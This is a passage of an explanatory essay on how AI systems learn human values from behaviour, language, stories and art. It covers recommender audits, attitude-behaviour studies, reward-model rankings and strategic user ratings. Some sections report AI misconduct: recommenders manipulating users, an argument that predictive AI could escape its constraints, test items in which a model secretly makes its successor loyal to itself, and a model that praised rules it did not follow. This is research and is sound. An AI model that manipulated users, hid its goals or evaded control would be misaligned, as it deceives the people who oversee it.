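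Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values. The simulation supports this, but partly because it was built so that its tricks never add to anyone's enjoyment. The negative scores also depend on the choice of 10 in the benefit formula. If every video were worth 5 points more, the most manipulative system would leave users better off than if they hadn't watched, but still worse off than under the system that served their values.

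They also recommend that AI systems learn values directly, instead of learning biases first and then deducing values from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes this difficult with behavioural data. Knowing people's biases can also make their values easier to infer, as it did in Chan and colleagues' simulations, so the same knowledge can help a system serve people or exploit them.

### The case for behavioural data

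Platforms have good reasons to use behaviour. Every visit produces behavioural data, but platforms rarely have survey answers or clicks on buttons such as "Do not recommend", as Milli and colleagues note. People also misdescribe what they want. Participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, suggested that engagement measures persist because they suit platforms, not because they reflect users' values. That may be true, but the explanation is also flattering to people who say they want serious news but click on gossip.

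Asking people helps only if they can express what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes, and 29% preferred the baseline feed. When participants instead specified their wishes through a structured manual process, 33% preferred the resulting feed and 28% preferred the baseline, but the difference was not significant.

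Platforms can also combine the two kinds of data. Milli and colleagues describe one method that uses passive behaviour, such as lingering on a post, only to the extent that it predicts what people say they want. Another method uses whether people come back to the platform. This might work because, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to return, but people may also open an app out of habit.

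### Lessons for other AI systems

*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) proposes that designers of recommendation systems learn from research on aligning AI with human values. Alignment researchers can also learn from recommendation systems. If a developer trained a chatbot to keep people talking, a long conversation could look the same in the record whether it was useful or just hard to leave. But many chatbots are trained on people's explicit judgements of answers. These are closer to Milli and colleagues' survey than to Twitter's record of replies, so the size of the errors on Twitter is a poor guide to their size in those chatbots.

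The audits also don't show that a company tried to learn its users' values and failed. Platforms make money from engagement, and a feed full of angry posts could result from a mistaken model of users, from a goal other than satisfying them, or from both. Kleinberg and colleagues separate the two causes, but only in theory.

Gorman and Armstrong extend their argument to much more powerful AI. They argue that a system able to predict how people will react can manipulate them to gain influence and escape its constraints, so it should learn people's values before it becomes powerful. Their simulation doesn't test this, because its recommender can only choose the next video.

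## How well do words show what people value?

Feeds get users' values wrong partly because a click doesn't show why someone clicked. People can explain their reasons in words. The mother can tell the household assistant that she orders pizza because she wants a free hour, which no number of receipts would show. Language models can also learn from the vast amount that people have written. But people rarely speak or write to report their values. They usually want something from a listener, and they leave out whatever the listener already knows.

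### One sentence, several values

Suppose someone says, "You really don't need to come on Sunday." What this suggests about the speaker's values depends on who is talking to whom:

| Speaker | Listener | What the speaker may want |
|---|---|---|
| A grandmother in good health | Her daughter | A visit, without feeling like a burden |
| A grandmother with flu | Her daughter | To keep the grandchildren healthy |
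| A grandmother | A salesman who has offered to call | To be left alone |
| A manager | An employee who fears redundancy | Weekend work, without having to ask for it |

A learner therefore needs a behavioural model for speech as well as for actions. Suppose the healthy grandmother would say this to her daughter 80% of the time if she wanted a visit and 90% if she didn't. A learner that started at 50% would end up only 53% confident that she doesn't want one. With the salesman, she might say it 5% of the time if she wanted him to come and 90% if she didn't. The same words would then make the learner 95% confident that she doesn't want him to come. If a record keeps the sentence but not the names, the learner can't tell which percentages apply.

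Speakers also avoid saying things that would make them look bad, which psychologists call *social desirability bias*. According to *The Influence of Social Desirability on Sexual Behavior Surveys* (King, 2022), people affected by it over-report behaviour their culture approves of and under-report behaviour it disapproves of. Where researchers can check the answers against facts, they find widespread and often extreme misreporting. Anonymity doesn't fully remove the bias. The effect may be much smaller on other subjects. *Social Desirability in Environmental Psychology Research* cites several studies suggesting that it plays only a minor role in surveys about the environment.

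The most basic values may hardly appear in text. The family's messages discuss which film to watch and who is collecting the children. Nobody writes that the house should not burn down, because nobody needs to hear it. A learner that judged importance by how often people mention something would rank the choice of film above the safety of the house.

### Do people do what they say?

The best-known evidence that words and deeds can differ comes from the United States in the 1930s. The sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the country with a young Chinese couple, at a time when prejudice against Asians was common. Only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to ask these businesses whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

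LaPiere's study doesn't show which response was sincere. In *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021) report the objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that LaPiere really found a gap between people's true attitudes and their questionnaire answers. They define a true attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so by definition the behaviour shows the true attitude. But if a clerk disliked Chinese guests and served the couple only to avoid a scene, the letter was the more honest response.

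A 2012 replication described by Ajzen and colleagues used requests to book a honeymoon at a bed and breakfast. When the requests came by email, owners refused or ignored men with male partners more often than men with female partners, but treated women the same whether their partner was male or female. When the researchers telephoned a different set of owners, all of them accepted. Refusing a booking by email is an action as well as a statement, so this experiment is better evidence that people respond differently when they deal with someone directly than that their words differ from their actions.

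Early attempts to predict behaviour from attitudes did badly. In 1937, the researcher Corey measured students' attitudes to cheating and then let them score their own tests. Their attitudes were almost useless for predicting who cheated. In 1969, the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed the studies published by then and found that correlations between attitudes and behaviour were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero.

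A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If half of a group holds an attitude and half performs the matching act, predicting the act from the attitude is right (1 + r)/2 of the time, where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.30 therefore gives 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Later reviews, which pool the results of many studies, found stronger relationships. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005) combined 797 studies. In *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, Glasman and Albarracín (2006) looked only at experiments in which people formed an attitude to something new. Ajzen and colleagues also report a 2013 review of racial attitudes, which found a much weaker link:

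| What the review compared | Correlation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Stated racial attitudes and behaviour | 0.19 | 60% |
| Attitudes and behaviour in general, with average social pressure and difficulty (*Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*) | 0.41 | 71% |
| New attitudes and later behaviour (Glasman and Albarracín) | 0.51 | 76% |

The first figure was too uncertain to rule out no relationship at all.

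Ajzen and colleagues attribute much of the variation to whether the attitude and the behaviour are equally specific. Most of the studies Wicker reviewed used a broad attitude to predict a single act. Someone's concern for the environment is a poor predictor of whether they will cycle to work on Tuesday, because the weather matters too, but it predicts their behaviour as a whole better. Suppose this concern correlates at 0.3 with each of ten acts, such as cycling and saving water, and the other influences on each act are independent of the concern and of each other. The concern will then correlate at about 0.7 with the total of the ten acts. Asking people about a particular act predicts that act better than asking about their general concern.

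The assistant should therefore not discard the mother's statement that she cares about healthy food because she ordered pizza one Thursday. It would learn more by comparing the statement with a year of dinners.

These correlations are partly between what people say about their attitudes and what they say about their behaviour. Kraus, in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior*, pooled 88 studies and found higher correlations when people reported their own behaviour. Someone who exaggerates their concern for the environment may also exaggerate how much they recycle. The size of this problem is hard to measure. In *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior*, attitudes correlated at 0.57 with what people intended to do, 0.31 with what they said they had done, and 0.34 with what they actually did, but the true value of the last correlation could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.67.

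People can also be sincere and wrong about what they will do. Ajzen and colleagues cite a study of people at high risk of HIV, including drug users and sex workers. Of those who intended always to use condoms with casual partners or clients, 72.5% later said they had done so, compared with 37.5% of those without that intention. The stated intention was informative, but more than a quarter of those who had it didn't keep to it. Ajzen and colleagues point out that people filling in a questionnaire find it hard to imagine how strong their emotions will be later. New soldiers, for example, may expect to be fearless under fire and then find that they are afraid.

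When someone's words and actions conflict, the conflict alone doesn't show which reflects their values. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* found that attitudes predict behaviour less well when people feel social pressure or think the behaviour is difficult. An employee who says family comes first but works every weekend may be saying what sounds good, or may be afraid of the manager. If fear of the manager explains the weekend work, what the employee says is better evidence of their values than what they do.

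### Whose words a model learns from

A survey researcher can choose whom to ask, but a language model learns from whoever wrote the text its developers collected. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) note that over 93% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 was in English. In 2020–21, about 98% of people in Northern Europe had internet access and so could post online, compared with 29% in Africa. Among those with access, money, education, disability and inclination affect who posts.

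The imbalance matters because ordinary phrases express values. Johnson and colleagues compare the American saying that "the squeaky wheel gets the grease" with the Japanese saying that the nail that sticks out gets hammered down. The first encourages people to speak up for themselves, while the second warns them not to stand out. A model trained on text in which the first is much more common may treat assertiveness as normal.

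Johnson and colleagues tested an early version of GPT-3 between June and October 2021, before OpenAI had done much to shape its behaviour. They asked it to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. The model described Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and turned a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel into an argument for controlling immigration. It turned Simone de Beauvoir's feminist criticism into dating advice based on gender stereotypes. It preserved the values in United Nations and UNESCO documents better, perhaps because many countries had already negotiated the wording.

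This evidence is about a model that no longer exists. The researchers chose the texts and interpreted the summaries themselves, and some of the changes may have been ordinary mistakes by a model that wasn't good at summarising. Such mistakes wouldn't explain why the summaries moved towards familiar American positions, but a few chosen examples can't show how often this happened.

### What reward models rank highly

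A newer study, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), used ten publicly available reward models to score every word, word fragment and symbol in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two models from the same developer, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", while the one built on Meta's Llama put "freedom" first. A statistical comparison of all ten suggested that reward models inherit some of their preferences from the language model they are built on. The values of the people who wrote the pretraining text may therefore affect the scores, as well as those of the annotators.

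Christian and colleagues then compared the models with people. On a website called EloEverything, volunteers see two things taken from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. The researchers collected 1.8 million of these choices by 12,515 users, covering about 7,500 entries. They used the reward models to score the same entries as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever. Some of the differences were large:

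| Entry | Rank among people | Average rank among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Computer | 95.5 | 1,352.5 |
| Black people | 202.55 | 6,591 |

On average, a reward model and the human ranking put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs. Half of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first.

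Christian and colleagues suggest that the low rank of "Breathing" may reflect a blind spot in learning values through language, without the experience of having a body. The low rank fits the idea that people rarely write about what they take for granted, but it is weak evidence. Rank 321 is in the top 5% of entries, and the two tasks were different. Volunteers compared two things, while the reward models scored replies to a question, and "Breathing" is an odd reply even from someone who values breathing highly. Some replies, such as "depends", scored well both as the best thing ever and as the worst, so a high score doesn't always mean that a model treats something as valuable.

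The human ranking isn't a reliable standard either. The volunteers chose to visit the website and had no particular reason to answer truthfully, and Christian and colleagues had no information about who they were. The number of comparisons also varied widely. "Evolution" appeared in 3,195, but the rapper Mac Miller appeared in only six. Another group might well rank something other than the universe first.

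The result for "Black people" is more worrying, because the entry fell from the top 3% to the bottom 15%. Christian and colleagues think the likely cause is training meant to make models harmless. The responses annotators reject often mention minority groups, since many of those responses are hateful. An annotator who rejects a racist answer objects to what it says about Black people, but a reward model may learn to score the words themselves low. If this explanation is right, the model learned something close to the opposite of the decent value the annotators expressed, but the training data for these models is too poorly documented to confirm it.

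### What a value word leaves open

Developers can avoid some of these problems by writing down the values they want. Edelman and colleagues argue that such "values-as-text" still leave too much undecided. In their example, a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam. A system instructed to be helpful could give the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas and leave the student to write the answers. All three could count as helpful, and the system might choose differently the next time.

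A list of value words also doesn't show which value takes priority when two conflict. With ten principles, 45 pairs could conflict. If a developer adds "but be safe" after something goes wrong, the system might start refusing all medical questions. Edelman and colleagues argue that developers can't predict such effects, because knowing how a system behaves with two principles doesn't show how it will behave when a third is added.

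They also object that a text can include things that aren't values. People who are asked for their values may reply with slogans such as "Family Values" or "Abolish the Police". A slogan may express a considered view about children or public safety, or it may only show which political side someone is on. A system can't determine which from the slogan alone. In one public exercise in writing principles for AI, participants contributed "The AI should be fun", which gives a system little guidance on how to respond to someone who is grieving.

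Edelman and colleagues propose representing values with more structure, including the reasons for them and how they relate to one another, though they accept that this work is still mostly theoretical. They think asking users what they mean isn't enough, because the system still needs some idea of what would count as a good answer. That is a fair point about values in general, but in the exam case one question about the teacher's rules might be enough.

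### Why alignment may need language anyway

LaCroix (2024) gives language a much stronger role in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, arguing that it is necessary for robust alignment but not sufficient.

The argument starts from what economists call the *principal–agent problem*, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf. LaCroix argues that such arrangements go wrong mainly because one side knows something the other doesn't. Suppose the principal thinks of a number, and both win a prize if the agent guesses it. They have the same goal, but the agent will probably fail because the principal can't tell the agent the number. Conversely, in the standard economic model, a principal who knew everything the agent knew could write a contract that made even a selfish agent behave as desired. Complex tasks require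 people to pass on complex information, and language is the most flexible way to do this because people can combine familiar words into an unlimited number of new messages.

LaCroix's second argument is that a fixed reward function is too rigid for values that change. Early AI programs failed because their designers had to write a rule for every situation. Machine learning made behaviour more flexible, but designers usually still fix the goals in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer the goals from behaviour, but many reward functions fit the same behaviour. It can also be slow, so if the grandmother is allergic to nuts, the family should tell the assistant before it orders dinner instead of leaving it to infer the allergy from what she doesn't eat.

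The contract argument is the weaker part of the case for AI. A contract controls a selfish agent only if someone can enforce it, and a powerful AI system might understand exactly what people want and still do something else. LaCroix accepts that the economic model is idealised. The arguments also don't rule out that another form of communication could be enough. But LaCroix says they support at least the weaker claim that language is very valuable for alignment, and the allergy example is hard to answer without accepting that claim.

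LaCroix was pessimistic about language models and described their output as literally meaningless. That now looks like a poor guide to what they can do, since models routinely carry out long, detailed written instructions. It also matters less to the argument than it seems, because LaCroix allows that a purely functional grasp of language could be enough to solve some of these problems.

If language is necessary, the criticism of values written as text is a reason to write better texts. A long document can include definitions, examples, reasons and an order of priority, which a list of value words lacks. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, generally puts OpenAI's own rules above a developer's instructions, and those above a user's. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models explains the reasons behind much of what it asks. Whether training makes a model act on such a document is a separate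 question.

A developer could write a rule for the take-home exam that the system should explain ideas but not complete work that a school will mark. The next student might say that the teacher allows AI, or might have a disability that makes writing slow. Edelman and colleagues contrast values-as-text with the law, which has procedures for interpreting its own rules. When a case falls between two laws, a court decides it, and later courts can follow the decision. A model usually has to interpret its constitution alone during a conversation, and it may reach a different answer in the next one.

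## What goes wrong when values are read from stories and art?

The instruction "be helpful" doesn't settle what to do when a student wants the answers to a take-home exam. A story about such a student could show what a teacher did, why, and how it turned out. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, argues that AI systems could learn social values from a culture's fiction in this way. Riedl's examples include the tale of George Washington confessing to chopping down a cherry tree. Stories can also include a character's thoughts, which an observer of real behaviour usually has to guess.

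Riedl suggests treating characters' actions as demonstrations of appropriate behaviour. This works for the story of George Washington confessing to cutting down the cherry tree, but characters in fiction also steal, lie and start wars, so a learner needs some way to tell which actions to copy.

### How stories become a reward function

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, tried the idea in a small simulated town, where an agent has to bring medicine home from a pharmacy. Stealing the medicine takes the fewest steps, so an agent that earned points only for getting it home would tend to steal. Their method uses stories to change the rewards:

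1. Combine the stories into a *plot graph*, a diagram that records which events must come before others and which never occur in the same story.
2. Turn the graph into a branching tree that contains every story the graph allows.
3. Give the agent points whenever it reaches the next event on a branch, and take away one point for anything else.

An event earns 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that include it, so an event in half the stories earns 5. The agent moves along the tree and can't collect points for the same event twice. This avoids the problem in Marklund and colleagues' climber example, where the camp gave a reward every day. Rewards like these depend on how an agent does a task as well as whether it finishes, which is also the purpose of a later method, *Story Shaping* (2023).

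After training, the agent saw a doctor, withdrew money from the bank and paid for the medicine. If it couldn't get a prescription, it bought a weaker medicine that didn't need one. However, Harrison and Riedl had drawn the plot graph by hand, and none of its 213 possible stories involved theft. The experiment shows that the method can train an agent to behave as approved stories describe, but not that it can work out which stories to approve.

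Harrison and Riedl's next experiment, in *Learning From Stories* (2016), used 60 short accounts in which online workers described how a bank robbery would go. Their system, Quixote, grouped similar sentences into events and matched the events to actions in a simulated bank with a robber called John and a teller called Sally. Without the stories, an agent rewarded for John's escape had him open the cash register and leave with the money, but with them it acted out a robbery like the ones the workers had described.

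Harrison and Riedl wanted believable characters for games, so this was a success. But Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) presented Quixote as a way to teach robots "value alignment", and for that purpose the result is worrying. Quixote rewards whatever the stories have in common, so an agent trained on these 60 stories would learn to rob banks.

The matching step caused further errors. In Harrison and Riedl's sample story, the police arrest John and a court convicts him. When Quixote accepted only very close matches between sentences and actions, it found no match for anything the police did, so the agent learned a robbery with no police and no punishment. When Quixote accepted looser matches, it treated many unrelated events as John showing Sally his gun, and rewarded him for doing so.

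Better language models would make fewer of these mistakes, but they couldn't recover details that the writers left out. Quixote fills small gaps, such as how to walk to the bank, by trial and error. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) doubts that stories contain enough detail for more sophisticated behaviour, such as driving.

### A comic strip with the answers included

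Some stories make it obvious which behaviour the author approves of. The comic strip *Goofus & Gallant*, which has appeared in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s, shows two boys in everyday situations. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus doesn't.

In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. They trained language models on half of the sentences to tell good behaviour from bad. The best model classified 91% of the other half correctly, while 20 people who tried the task agreed with the strip 82% of the time.

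The researchers then tried the models on events from science fiction and from *Plotto*, an old handbook of plots for writers. Paid raters had labelled these events, and the researchers had discarded those that caused too much disagreement:

| Source of the events | Always giving the commoner answer | Best model trained only on the comic | Best model after extra training on that source |
|---|---|---|---|
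| *Plotto* | about 74% | 74% | 84% |
| Science fiction | about 63% | 73% | 87% |

The first column is derived from the precision and recall figures in the paper. It shows that the 74% for *Plotto* is less impressive than it looks, although the model's answers correlated with the raters' at 0.34. Some of what the models learned from the comic carried over to other fiction, but they needed labelled examples from the new source to do well.

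The labels are also questionable, because Frazier and colleagues told the raters to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in context. A villain's lie can be unsurprising and still be unacceptable.

A good-or-bad label also doesn't show which value is at stake. *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2022) sorts the strip's lessons into 13 principles, such as patience, caution and friendliness. When people read a description of a scene and chose the principle it illustrated, their first choice matched the label only 14% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. A model trained on 617 labelled scenes matched it 32% of the time. The human result covers only 13 scenes, and more than one principle can fit the same scene. Still, it suggests that readers can agree that Goofus behaved badly without agreeing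 on why.

Some actions are partly good and partly bad. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, report that their model struggled with an example in which a boy says, "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry". Breaking the camera was bad, but admitting it was good.

Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that their models learn American norms, and that someone could train a model to favour bad behaviour by swapping the labels. The boys' names therefore supply a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong describes, because they show which behaviour the author approves of. Most fiction has no such labels, so readers have to work out the author's view for themselves.

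### Five ways to misread a story

Suppose the household assistant reads this passage in the daughter's favourite book, about the girl who runs away to live with wolves:

> I only took my brother's bread because he never finishes it. He cried, but he cries at everything. The wolves were perfectly polite and did not ask where my shoes were. I have never been happier. Some nights I can see our kitchen window from the hill, and I stay until the light goes out.

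A learner that took every sentence at face value would go wrong in several ways:

| Detail | What a literal learner infers | What most readers would infer | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl takes the bread | Taking a brother's food is acceptable | She did something wrong | Depicting an act is not endorsing it |
| "He cries at everything" | The brother's distress doesn't matter | She is making excuses | The narrator is unreliable |
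| "I have never been happier" | Children are happier away from home | She is homesick | The line is ironic |
| The wolves are polite | Wolves are safe company | Animals behave like people in this kind of story | A genre convention looks like a fact or a norm |
| She runs away | Children often run away | A quiet evening at home wouldn't have made a story | Fiction over-represents conflict |

Even if the assistant read the book perfectly, it would learn only what the author thinks. The daughter may love the book for its pictures of wolves, or because the girl comes home at the end.

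### Narrators who can't be trusted

The critic Wayne Booth defined the *unreliable narrator* in 1961 as one who doesn't speak or act in accordance with the norms of the work. A value learner therefore has to know what a book treats as right before it can recognise that the narrator is unreliable, but it is reading the book to find that out. Human readers manage because they already know a good deal about the things stories describe, such as family, food and homesickness.

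Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, looked for more concrete signs of unreliable narration, including defensive remarks, memory lapses, contradictions by other characters, and a resemblance to stock figures such as the naive observer. They asked ten people who had studied English literature to label 817 passages from fiction, blogs, Reddit posts and hotel reviews, and the independent labels agreed well. They then tested six language models on the same task and concluded that it was very difficult for the models.

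Newer models may do better. The study's labels also don't quite measure what a value learner needs. Under its definitions, a hotel guest who honestly admits to a poor memory counts as unreliable. A model could learn to spot such admissions and still miss that the girl on the hill wants to go home. The study also leaves out narrators who lie on purpose, whose words are at least as misleading about values.

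### Why stories exaggerate conflict

Riedl points out that any story worth telling is unusual in some way. A news report about a bank robbery leaves out what all bank robberies have in common, and nobody reports an ordinary trip to the bank. Suppose one bank visit in 100,000 ends in a robbery, and people tell a story about every robbery but about only one in 100,000 ordinary visits. Then half the stories about bank visits would be about robberies.

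*Plotto* explicitly selects for conflict, since it is built on the theory that "Purpose, opposed by obstacle, yields conflict". A learner that treated its plots as a sample of human life would greatly overestimate how often people betray their friends. It could also conclude that people enjoy betrayal, when they may only enjoy reading about it.

A learner can correct part of this error if it knows why people tell stories. Riedl notes that when a story is about something unexpected, we can often infer that the opposite is normal. For example, a story that dwells on a guest leaving without paying suggests that guests usually pay. Riedl also suggests asking people to write about typical events, or using children's books about events such as a first visit to the doctor. These sources are better evidence about ordinary expectations, but a learner will find less in them about the difficult choices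 that make fiction attractive.

Genre makes the correction harder. Readers of detective stories accept an amateur who hides evidence from the police until the last chapter, but few would want a neighbour to do the same. Frazier and colleagues had to tell their raters to judge events in science fiction by the standards of the fictional universe. A learner that mixes genres without such guidance could mistake plot conventions for social norms.

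### Can stories about AI change how an AI behaves?

Pretraining text includes many factual and fictional descriptions of AI systems that deceive or attack people. The writers usually mean these as warnings, but a model trained on this text could still learn to predict that an AI assistant behaves like the AIs described in it.

*Alignment Pretraining* tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The researchers compared four kinds of pretraining text:

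- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text, with whatever it contained about AI.
- **Filtered:** the same kind of text after the removal of most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000.
- **Added misaligned AI:** unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs choose harmful actions.
- **Added aligned AI:** unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs face similar situations and choose well.

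The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film summaries. The researchers tested the models with 4,174 questions, written with the help of another AI system. Each described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own.

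The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 were *held out*, meaning that the researchers had written no documents to match them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after post-training. The post-trained models also had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless:

| Pretraining text | Matched questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Matched questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
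|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Added misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Added aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The strongest result is the last row, because descriptions of well-behaved AIs greatly reduced misaligned choices even on questions the documents didn't cover.

The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. Filtering out discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the matched questions and 18 on the held-out ones, so ordinary writing about AI seems to have made the models more misaligned. However, the filter removed technical discussion as well as fiction, so this doesn't show that stories were responsible. Adding more bad examples raised misaligned choices by only 6 points on the matched questions and had no effect on the held-out ones.

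The timing of the bad examples also mattered. When the researchers added them only in roughly the last tenth or the last hundredth of pretraining, the models made misaligned choices on 42% and 43% of the matched questions after post-training, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Bad examples can therefore do harm that persists after post-training, even though they didn't in the main experiment.

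The study has several weaknesses. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the 45% and 51% could partly reflect guessing by small models. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The researchers wrote documents to match nearly two-thirds of the questions, and the held-out questions dealt with similar themes in the same format. They trained each model only once because of the cost, and they didn't use the more elaborate post-training that leading developers use.

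### Stories compared with plain descriptions

The synthetic documents were mostly short and direct, so the researchers also tried longer fiction. They rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind AI, such as a cheerful and loyal AI companion in *Huckleberry Finn*. Another set of stories featured a virtuous character with an invented name. Both kinds of fiction worked much less well than the direct documents. However, when the researchers asked the model to act as the virtuous character, it made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. This suggests that it had learned something about that character but did not apply it to AI assistants.

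This result is evidence against the idea that good role models in fiction are enough, but the comparison between stories and descriptions wasn't fair. The direct documents covered the same dangers as the test, while the novels were mostly plot and scenery. Anthropic has since reported that stories of well-behaved AIs helped in its own training experiments.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, compared showing with telling more directly. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers choose crews for trading ships, and trained models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules. Later training demonstrated only five of the rules. One of these models followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't read about the charter. The improvement was smaller when the documents said in general terms that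 dispatchers obeyed these two rules but didn't show particular decisions. This supports Riedl's view that examples of conduct are useful.

The same study shows how easily such lessons can fail. Baines and colleagues gave a model that had read about the charter 8,192 further examples, in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 2% of the further examples favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still spoke in favour of it when asked. The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that leading developers may use better methods, but a model that can explain the moral of a story may still not act on it.

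### Pictures and music

There is little evidence that AI systems can learn values from pictures, and even less for music. In one direct test, a 2025 study by the Goofus and Gallant researchers, a model that saw only the drawings told good behaviour from bad 72% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have been right about 59% of the time. A model that read only the words for the same panels scored 73%, and one that used both scored 77%. In the researchers' 2022 study, however, adding the drawings made the model slightly worse at naming the principle. Both studies used drawings made to teach children a lesson, unlike most art.

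A more common approach is to train a model on *aesthetic ratings*, the scores people give to pictures or music for how good they look or sound. These ratings are evidence about taste, but they raise the problem of depiction again, because someone can give a photograph of a burning house 9 out of 10 without wanting houses to burn.

Averaging also hides disagreement, as it does with chatbot answers. A picture that half the raters score 10 and half score 2 averages 6, so it ranks below one that everyone scores 7. If developers then use the scores to choose an image generator's training pictures, the training set will contain less of the art that divides people. It will also contain less work by artists who block the use of their art, however raters would have scored it.

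## Do people behave differently when they know a system is learning from them?

The mother ordered salads for a fortnight to stop the assistant suggesting crisps, so her orders are poor evidence of what she likes to eat. They are better evidence of what she wants the assistant to do, but only if the assistant infers why she ordered salads.

### Why exaggeration can pay

Suppose three housemates rate from 0 to 10 how spicy their dinners should be, and the assistant cooks to the mean. Ana wants 3, Raj wants 5 and Cleo wants 6:

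| What they report | Ana | Raj | Cleo | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4.7 | 5 |
| Cleo exaggerates | 3 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Ana and Cleo exaggerate | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Cleo gets exactly the dinner she wants by reporting 10. Ana can respond by reporting 0, and after that nobody can do better by changing their rating. The resulting dinner is a reasonable compromise, but the record makes the housemates seem to disagree by 10 points when they really disagree by 3.

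If the assistant used the median, Cleo would gain nothing by exaggerating. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can do better by misreporting. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes such rules as menus. Other people's reports determine which outcomes are on a person's menu, and the rule gives that person their favourite. With Ana at 3 and Raj at 5, Cleo can produce any median from 3 to 5, and honestly reporting 6 gets her 5, the best available. Under the mean, she can produce anything from 2.7 to 6, but reporting honestly gets her only 4.7.

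Cleo's influence shrinks as the group grows. Adding 4 points to her rating moves the mean of three people by 1.3 points, but the mean of 1,000 people by only 0.004. In a personal feed she has nobody to outvote, but she may still distort her clicks because she expects the system to misread them. For example, she might skip a cat video she would enjoy, for fear of seeing nothing but cats afterwards.

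### An experiment with a music player

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people adapt their behaviour in this way. They recruited 750 people to use a music player they had built, and analysed data from 657 of them. Each person had two five-minute listening sessions in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player picked songs at random, regardless of what people did.

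The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest received no hint.

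People told that likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people told that listening time mattered. People who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than those who didn't. They also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, as if they were sorting through the music instead of enjoying it. A platform that counted likes could therefore mistake a change in people's beliefs about its algorithm for a change in their tastes.

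Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the hint about listening time reduced likes, even though it didn't mention them, and that the promise of recommendations increased clicks on controls that no instruction had mentioned. However, if people were using likes to steer their recommendations, the hints should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations, and the study found no strong evidence of this. The effect of promising recommendations is therefore better evidence of planning than the effect of the hints.

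The extra likes may have been sincere. The experiment didn't measure whether people gave a thumbs-up to songs they disliked, although some said they had. One participant hated a song by the band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk.

### How common this is outside experiments

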